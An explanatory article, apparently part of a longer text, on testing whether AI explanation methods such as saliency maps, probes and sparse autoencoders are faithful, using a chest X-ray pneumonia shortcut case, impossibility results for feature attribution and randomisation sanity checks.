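# Testing whether AI explanation and diagnosis methods can be trusted

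## What explanation methods claim, and why the claims need testing

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns a statement about why the model behaves as it does. People want such statements because a modern neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by reading those numbers. Diagnosis tools look for faults in a model, or for behaviour that it learned in training but that ordinary use does not reveal. Both kinds of tool can give convincing but false answers, so researchers also test the tools themselves. They call this meta-evaluation, to distinguish it from evaluating the model.

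### A pneumonia classifier and its shortcut

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without; guessing gives 0.5.) This drop in performance makes the study a good case for comparing explanation methods.

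The likely cause was that the networks used the hospital an image came from as a clue to pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify an image's source was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were relying on the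 hospital.

Now take one Mount Sinai X-ray with a high pneumonia score, and ask why it scored high.

### What each kind of method would return

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Here, $f(x)$ is the pneumonia score of image $x$. Five ways of computing the map are common. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the three that use gradients.

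- The plain gradient method takes the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the pneumonia score changes as pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter, and uses its absolute size.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $\hat{x}$ (neutral values, such as an all-black image), moves in small steps to the real X-ray, and adds up the slopes along the way: $a_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x} + t(x-\hat{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$.
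- Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse maps $A_k$, each responding to some pattern. It weights every map by the average gradient of $f$ with respect to that map, adds them up, and keeps the positive part.
- LIME switches patches of the image off in many random combinations, records $f$ each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. A patch's coefficient is its score.
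- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A patch's score is the average change in $f$ when that patch joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the patches could join; in practice the software estimates this from a sample.

Any of the five might colour the Mount Sinai patient's lower right lung, or the corner of the image, where technicians place a small metal token to distinguish left from right. Zech and colleagues published heat maps in which the token is bright, but these came from the network that identifies the hospital. They show that the token helps to identify a hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network uses it.

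Other methods read the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an image. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. It might show that the patient's sex is readable at layer 12, but this would not establish that the network uses the patient's sex. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could read sex from the activations of pretrained image networks with an AUC of 0.942, yet when they subtracted the linear trace of sex, the detection of chest findings worsened by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing its linear trace worsened detection more (0.018). The subtraction removed only linear traces, so a more flexible classifier could still recover sex from what remained.

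A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. Its builders hope each feature will stand for one concept. For this patient, the features might be named "pleural fluid" and "pacemaker". *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) describes an attempt to have a language model name such features and compose radiology reports from the names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of the full activations' performance on downstream tasks, and a separate language model judged that the features matched single concepts. So the features carry useful information and their names seem to fit, but these results don't show whether a particular classifier relies on the named concepts.

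A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, it might be a dozen channels that detect the metal token and pass a signal to the pneumonia output. Researchers often look for circuits by activation patching. They copy activations from one run of the network into another, say from a run on an NIH image into the run on the Mount Sinai image, and see whether the output changes.

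If the classifier can write, a user can ask it to explain its answer. It might reply that there is an opacity in the right lower lobe. Language models also often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. Tracing methods list training images and estimate how the patient's score would have changed if each one had been left out of training. A list of mostly Mount Sinai images would be a hint that the classifier relies on which hospital an image came from.

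Auditing tools look for hidden behaviour in the model in general rather than in its response to one patient. A successful audit might find that the model raises its score whenever a particular token is present. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also read or change its internals.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If the pneumonia network responds to the metal token, a heat map centred on the token is faithful even though it looks absurd. A map over an inflamed lung would look right but be false. Camburu warns, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking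 Faithfulness* (2023), that even a sound argument for the right answer need not describe how the model got there. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce similar ones, regardless of how the classifier reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

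An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of wrong answers, even though all of the system's explanations would be false.

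Comparisons with experts need the same care. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of 520 findings when the classifier was a convolutional network, and for 38.1% when it was a vision transformer, a newer design. When radiologists marked a single point themselves, it fell inside the outline for 88.8%. Low resolution may explain some of the maps' misses, since *SHAMSUL* (2023) found that Grad-CAM marks much broader areas on chest X-rays than experts do. But a map can also miss because it accurately shows that the network was using something outside the outline. If a network relies on cues to which hospital took the X-ray, a faithful map should point to those cues, even when they lie outside the outline.

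### Nothing to mark the answer against

The central difficulty in testing these methods is that nobody normally knows a trained network's true reason for its output, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for a correct answer that they know independently of the method being tested.

A radiologist can outline where the disease is, but the outline doesn't show what the network used, so it can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. More generally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

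Examining the map more closely does not help either. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on scoring explanations, lays out the possibilities. If the map highlights the metal token, either the network uses the token and the map is right, or the network uses the lungs and the map is wrong. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may still be using the token. This case is more dangerous because nobody is likely to investigate.

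The mathematics does not pick out a single answer either. Many attribution methods satisfy a rule called completeness, under which the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the reference input:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(\hat{x})$$

Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels. A map explaining the model's output for one of these images has 50,176 scores, one for each pixel, but only one equation constrains them, so infinitely many maps satisfy it. Designers therefore add further rules, such as requiring a score of zero for any pixel that has no effect on the model's output. Wang and colleagues consider such rules desirable but warn that a method can follow them and still produce nothing meaningful.

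Some models avoid the problem. If a bank scores loan applicants with a weighted sum of five figures, anyone can read the weights and see how the score was produced. Jacovi and Goldberg caution against assuming the same of every model whose designers call it interpretable. Attention weights, which record how strongly a language model draws on each word of its input, were once considered interpretable, but later tests cast doubt on this.

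Researchers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the model and work out what else should be true if it is right. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this with COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their saliency maps often highlighted the markers that show left and right on an X-ray. When they swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction the maps implied. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less. This is good evidence that the classifiers used the markers, but the other regions the maps highlighted would need their own tests.

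Indirect tests like these rely on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three in the tests then in use. Some testers assume that two models which make the same predictions must reason alike, so a method that explains them differently has failed. Others assume that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs if it gives similar outputs. Testers who delete parts of the input assume that the parts contribute independently. All three assumptions can be false. The first would be false if one network used the lungs and another the token, and the two could still give much the same labels on Mount Sinai and NIH images. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies the model. They would rather testers measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs than collect counterexamples.

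In the order in which a tester would normally use them, the main kinds of test are these:

1. State the claim precisely enough that some possible result would refute it.
2. Randomise the model's weights, as Adebayo and others did in 2018, and see whether the explanation changes (a sanity check, meaning a minimum that any working method should pass and that proves little when passed).
3. Repeat the explanation after harmless changes to the input or the settings, and with rival methods, and see how far the answers agree.
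4. Remove or replace whatever the explanation calls important, and compare the effect on the output with that of removing something at random.
5. Plant a known reason in a model and see whether the method finds it; for auditing tools, the planted models go by the name of model organisms.
6. Run a simpler or random method on the same task, to learn whether the new one adds anything.
7. Give the explanations to people with a job to do, and measure whether they do it better.

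### How much testing goes on

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, surveyed both the research literature and people who use explanation methods. For the literature survey, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from six editions of the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The questions covered what each paper claims to do, not its quality. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a study with users.

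Of 25 answers checked by hand, 22 (88%) were judged correct. An error rate of about one in eight would barely change the 77% figure. The two 11% figures could be much too high or too low, but new methods would still far outnumber user studies.

They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of these, 44.1% said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is largely a check on plausibility, and 35.3% had used a quantitative measure. Eight respondents (23.5%) had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and five of them expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their existing beliefs. Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

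The sample is small, with each respondent accounting for about three percentage points. Because 70.6% of respondents work in academia, the survey is a poor guide to what hospitals or banks do. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more likely to reply, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. And a tool can help its users without giving them any accurate information about the model, as with the system that highlights punctuation.

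Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put definitions and tests ahead of new methods. They consider the objection that deep learning itself advanced by trial and error, before theory caught up. They reply that new deep learning architectures had to improve predictions that anyone could measure, and that explanation research has no comparable way to measure whether a method is better than the last one.

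## Stating a claim that a test could refute

Nobody can test the statement "the metal token matters to the pneumonia network" as it stands, because it could mean several things, some of which could be true and others false. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the field's trouble to this kind of vagueness. Designers often publish an explanation method as an algorithm without saying what problem it solves. The LIME paper, for instance, did not define which features it would be correct to highlight. Whatever LIME highlights therefore counts as important by definition, and no result could show that it was wrong.

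### Five claims people read into explanations

1. The network used this part of the input. For example, the token contributed to this patient's high score. It counts against the claim if a tester paints over the token and the score stays the same.
2. Changing this part would move the output in a stated direction. A brighter token, say, would raise the score. The claim is false if the score falls.
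3. The network encodes this property. A probe can read the patient's sex from layer 12. It counts against the claim if the probe does no better than chance on new patients.
4. The network uses this property. The patient's sex affects the pneumonia score. It counts against the claim if a tester removes sex from the activations and the score doesn't move.
5. This tool will reveal a fault nobody suspected. Someone who had never heard of the token problem would discover it. It counts against the claim if people with the tool find hidden faults no more often than people without it.

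Showing that a network encodes a property does not show that it uses that property. Kim and colleagues found that chest X-ray networks encoded sex but hardly relied on its linear trace. Changing the activations may not settle the question either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with language models that explain their own decisions, points out that altering an activation can shift the output whatever that activation represents. A tester therefore needs a control for the particular property, such as altering an unrelated property by the same amount.

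The word "uses" is also ambiguous. A model might take account of age only to correct a blood-pressure reading, although age alone does not help predict the disease (statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable). It is also easy to mistake a claim about the model's output for one about the world. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a bank's model that would approve a loan if the applicant's salary were higher. This describes the model but does not show whether a higher salary would make the applicant more likely to repay.

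The claim about unsuspected faults is harder to test because the tester can't start from a known fault. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish fixing a known error from anticipating one that no existing test covers. Suppose nobody had thought of gender bias in machine translation. A researcher might notice that a model's internal directions for profession and gender overlap, then write test sentences about female doctors to see if the translations go wrong. Explaining a known error would be weak evidence that a tool can help anticipate an unsuspected one.

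### One score, two opposite behaviours

A single explanation can be right for one of these claims and wrong for another. Take two models with one input each, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$. Both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. Integrated Gradients, with 0 as the reference input, adds up the slopes in between. For $g$ at $x = 1$ this gives

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 (4 - 6t)\,dt = 4 - 3 = 1.$$

The score for $f$ is also 1. Both scores are right about whether the input contributed to the output, since moving the input from 0 to 1 moved the output from 0 to 1. But many users would also take a positive score to mean that raising the input raises the output. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 but lowers $g$ to 0.77. $g$ peaks at $x = 2/3$ and is already falling by $x = 1$, but the total change from 0 to 1 doesn't show this.

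Every model of the form $sx - (s-1)x^2$, not just the one with coefficients 4 and 3, gets a score of 1 at $x = 1$. Its slope there is $2 - s$, which can be any number.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores obey the sum rule from the previous section, where the reference output may be an average over several inputs. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The theorem also requires a rich enough class of models. Roughly, for each model, the class must contain another that behaves differently near the input and makes up for it elsewhere, as $g$ does. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

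No rule that looks only at the scores can guess better than chance, in the worst case, whether the output will rise or fall when a feature increases. The two small models have identical scores, so a rule that answers "rises" with probability $p$ for $f$ must do the same for $g$. It is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and right about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities add up to 1, so for at least one of the models the rule is right with probability at most $1/2$.

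A tester can still find the direction despite the theorem. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the score gives the direction. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives it directly. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and for $g$ at $x = 1$ it correctly gives −2. For larger changes, a tester can run the model on the changed input, as with $x = 1.1$ above.

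The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often SHAP scores mislead in practice, and trained networks may seldom behave like $g$. Still, anyone who wants to read directions from SHAP scores would have to check them by querying their own network, which would give them the answer for those inputs without SHAP.

### Four ways a test can mislead

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts the failures of explanation methods into four kinds. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

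Estimation error comes from noise, too little data, or running many tests without correcting for their number. The paper's example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews varied along many directions, and some of these correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 200 unrelated directions would produce about ten such correlations by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove most of them.

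Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the model badly. For example, if a model outputs $x_1 x_2$ and both inputs are 1, setting either input to its reference value of 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to 0. Separate scores that predict these drops by addition would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. Scoring whole groups of features, as the paper's proposed method does, can work.

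A tester can measure one thing and make a claim about another. *Dead Salmons* describes an experiment in which a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the raw word vectors of pythia-160m, a small language model, and explained about 45% of the variation. None of the network's layers have processed the text at that point. So finding coordinates in a later layer with a probe doesn't by itself show that the layers computed a map.

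*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends stating the exact quantity a method targets, called the estimand, and comparing it with the claim. The comparison uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which has three levels: what occurs together, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened otherwise. Probe accuracy measures what occurs together, but "the network uses this property" is a claim about interventions.

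Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for this mismatch in 10 papers on the internal workings of networks. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its measurements would support its causal claims, and the papers often offered a good metric score instead. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers deliberately, so the sample can't show how common the practice is. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, had similar results, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules.

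The remaining kind is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. *Dead Salmons* treats this as the deepest problem because collecting more of the same data doesn't solve it. The paper divides it into two types.

Underspecification mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as attribution, probes and SAEs. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", choosing the masculine form, and one neuron appears to control that choice. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is inferring gender from profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could distinguish the two explanations, but no sentence like those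 in the training data can. The usual remedy is to restrict the explanations allowed, for example by using simpler probes.

Overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for a behaviour, mainly affects experiments on a network's internals. In an example from *Dead Salmons*, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit by setting everything outside a candidate circuit to 0 and checking that the output stays the same. $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are the same size.

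A different experiment, setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, rules out the explanation that includes only $B$, because that explanation predicts 0 and the real network outputs 1. The same experiment on $B$ rules out the explanation that includes only $A$, leaving the circuit that contains both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations.

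Overdetermination also complicates the test for whether the pneumonia network used the token. If the network can recognise the hospital from either the token or the image border, painting over the token may not change its output. The tester would need to cover each one separately, then both together.

### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about a model's workings. A claim is falsifiable if some targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and still holds on inputs unlike those used to find it. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave under new conditions. They grade four families of methods against these standards. One family is concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to predict concepts named by experts and then derive the answer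 from them.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The grades are judgements in a position paper, unsupported by measurements, and a single grade for a whole family is crude. One case does support the "no" for SAEs, though. In 2024, Kissane and others trained an SAE on a model's activations from chat conversations and found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

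These standards only partly overlap with the four failure modes. Reproducibility guards against estimation error, but a mismatch can also be reproducible. A probe that reads coordinates from raw word vectors will do so every time, which is a reason not to give too much weight to the "yes" for probes. Prediction deals with rival explanations. Lee and colleagues note that both readings of the "doctor" neuron could pass for reproducible, and that only their different predictions for unfamiliar sentences could decide between them. Misspecification would also lead to failed predictions, but to identify it as the cause, a tester would still have to measure how badly the best available explanation fits.

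### What to settle before the test

A tester should write down four things before seeing any results: the claim, the inputs it covers, the comparison method, and the result that would count as failure. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Grad-CAM can find what its pneumonia network relies on.

The claim might be that covering the hottest region of a Grad-CAM map lowers the pneumonia score more than covering another region of the same size. The population might be 500 Mount Sinai X-rays with high scores, drawn at random before anyone has looked at their maps. The comparison method could be a rule that picks the brightest patch of the X-ray, since a map that does no better than this adds little. If Grad-CAM were no better than the rule, its region would lower the score more on about 250 of the images, so the tester might count any result below 300 as a failure. Another tester could defend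 a different threshold, but should also choose it before anyone has looked at the maps.

Part of stating a testable claim is specifying the details of the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It recommends that researchers report how they define the model's output when features are missing, which reference inputs they use, what path or set of changes they apply, and what the scores must add up to. In practice, people often choose a method for reasons other than its assumptions. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and 29.4% cited rigorous research.

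Fixing one of these details is unlikely to be enough. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often evidence about circuits flipped under different but defensible analysis choices. The flip rate was 0.73, and standardising the most influential choice, the metric, removed only 0.14 of that. The researchers had published a timestamped plan before the main run.

The kind of evidence that would refute a claim depends on the claim. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes claims that a mathematical check can refute, such as the claim that a model's output never changes when its input is rotated, from claims that need an experiment on models. A claim that people can predict what a model will do must be tested in a study with people.

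*Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from these requirements. A researcher who is browsing heat maps for ideas has no claim to test yet. Once the maps suggest one, the researcher should test it on X-rays other than those that suggested it.

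## Randomising the model to see whether the explanation changes

If a saliency map explains what the pneumonia network learned, erasing that learning should change the map. The simplest way to erase it is to replace the trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some popular methods gave nearly the same maps for a random network as for a trained one.

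One of their examples is close to the pneumonia case. They took a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and explained its output with Guided Backprop, a variant of the plain gradient method. Then they replaced all the network's weights with random ones and ran Guided Backprop again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could learn something about the X-ray from either map, but nothing about what the network had learned in training.

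### Random weights and shuffled labels

To run the weights test, a tester computes maps for a fixed set of images, randomises the network's weights, computes the maps again for the same images and compares each pair. There are three versions:

- Randomise all the weights at once.
- Start at the output layer and work down, randomising one more layer each time until none of the training is left (cascading randomisation). This shows how quickly the map degrades.
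- Randomise a single layer and leave the others as they were. This shows which layers the map depends on.

In the labels test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that any X-ray might carry any diagnosis, and trains a new network of the same design on them. Large networks can memorise even random labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data, though its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The tester then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, they can't be explaining how X-rays relate to diagnoses, because the network trained on shuffled labels couldn't have learned that.

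Adebayo and colleagues ran the weights test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomised its weights in 17 stages. They also ran the test on two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). They ran the labels test only on the small networks.

### Measuring how similar two maps are

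They compared the maps with three measures as well as by eye.

Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values, which don't distinguish strong evidence for a class from strong evidence against it.

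The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $c$, it is

$$\left(\frac{k_1 + 2m_Am_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\right)\left(\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}\right),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The left factor compares average brightness and the right one compares patterns.

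The third measure divides each map into cells, counts the directions in which brightness changes within each cell to form a histogram of gradients, and correlates the two maps' histograms. Maps with the same outlines score high.

To find out what values these measures take for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The averages were all within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means two maps share some structure.

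### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weights test because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network's ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

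Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. In the map for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The correlation of signed values, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients therefore passes the test on signed values but looks doubtful on absolute values. The same was true of gradient times input, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value.

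The labels test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided Backprop maps changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients changed many signs but left the digit's shape visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

### Why a random network's map still shows the object

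Many of these maps look like the output of an edge detector, a standard piece of image software that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen with a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter with weights $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope of its output with respect to the pixel at $(i,j)$ is

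$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the signal through and 0 elsewhere. Over a uniform patch of sky, all nine neighbouring positions are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same slope and the map is flat. At the edge of a wing, some positions are on and others off, and the slope changes. This happens with almost any filter weights, including random ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold in deeper networks, but they prove it only for this one.

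Another reason Integrated Gradients shows the object is that its formula multiplies the summed slopes by $x_i - \hat{x}_i$, the difference between the pixel and the reference input. With a black reference input, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network does, so a white digit on a black background stays visible.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this by leaving the multiplier out. On an Inception network, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation was about half as high without the multiplier as with it, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. They also ran the weights test on BERT, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Here Integrated Gradients passed even with the multiplier. BERT represents each word by a long list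 of numbers, and the software adds up their scores to give one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern is left. They recommend computing maps both with and without the multiplier to show how much of the map comes from the input alone.

### Does the choice of images decide the result?

An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The maps would then look alike even if the explanation method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the 2018 results. ImageNet photos have a milder form of the problem, since they often show one centred object.

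In causal terms, the task affects the map in two ways: it determines what the network learns, and it determines which images the tester uses. To isolate the effect of the network, Yona and Greenfeld average over the tasks $t$ that an image $x$ could have come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect used a single natural task for each image.

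Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network has to use parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, the network had to tell whole digits from half-erased ones. In another, each picture paired a photo from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from a second group, such as a baboon, and the label named only the item from the first group. After training, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the espresso. With random weights, they highlighted both photos. Guided Backprop therefore passed, and the test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

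So Guided Backprop's maps do depend on the network in some cases. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Their result also doesn't change the finding for the bone X-ray, where the map was the same with and without training. Success on images of espressos and baboons is little evidence that the method will work on bone X-rays. It makes sense to run the test on the network and images in question, and to add a few composite images where there is a known reason for the trained network to rely on only one part.

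### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weights test disagreed with another kind of test. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest, and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both in the weights test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the network's units layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, also did substantially better than those two methods. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring has its own faults, because it produces unnatural images and different ways of altering an image give different results. They offer two reasons why the tests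 disagreed so widely.

Noisy maps do well on this test because of how similarity is measured. If a map is random noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, and the right-hand factor of SSIM shrinks to $k_2/(k_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is tiny. A program that ignored the network and output new noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. In the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, two maps of Gaussian noise had an average SSIM of 0.00023. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, so part of the plain gradient's good score may come from noise.

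The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers still respond strongly to a fish and weakly to the lake around it, the strong signals will usually dominate even when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single neuron that takes in two groups of activations. Suppose the groups are the same size and every activation in one is at least ten times any in the other. When the strong group's randomly weighted sum is positive, the weak group's sum equals or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore still highlight the fish rather than the lake.

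Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, add to the effect. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has these connections, and found that the outputs before and after were strongly correlated and the LRP maps barely changed. This was the correct result for the maps, because the network's behaviour hadn't changed much either.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model changes. They advise using the test only to decide whether the map changed at all, and never to rank methods by how much it changed. They also suggest comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections, but concede that these fixes have to be adapted to each architecture.

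The argument about strong activations is most convincing when the lower layers keep their trained weights. It is less convincing when a map stays the same even though every layer is random, as the Guided Backprop map of the bone X-ray did.

### The same test on object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on networks that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. They applied Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each to three detectors, then scored the maps by eye for 15 randomly chosen detections. A score near the maximum of 7 meant that randomising the weights had changed the maps in the expected ways.

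| Detector | Guided Backprop (plain and smoothed) | Integrated Gradients (plain and smoothed) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

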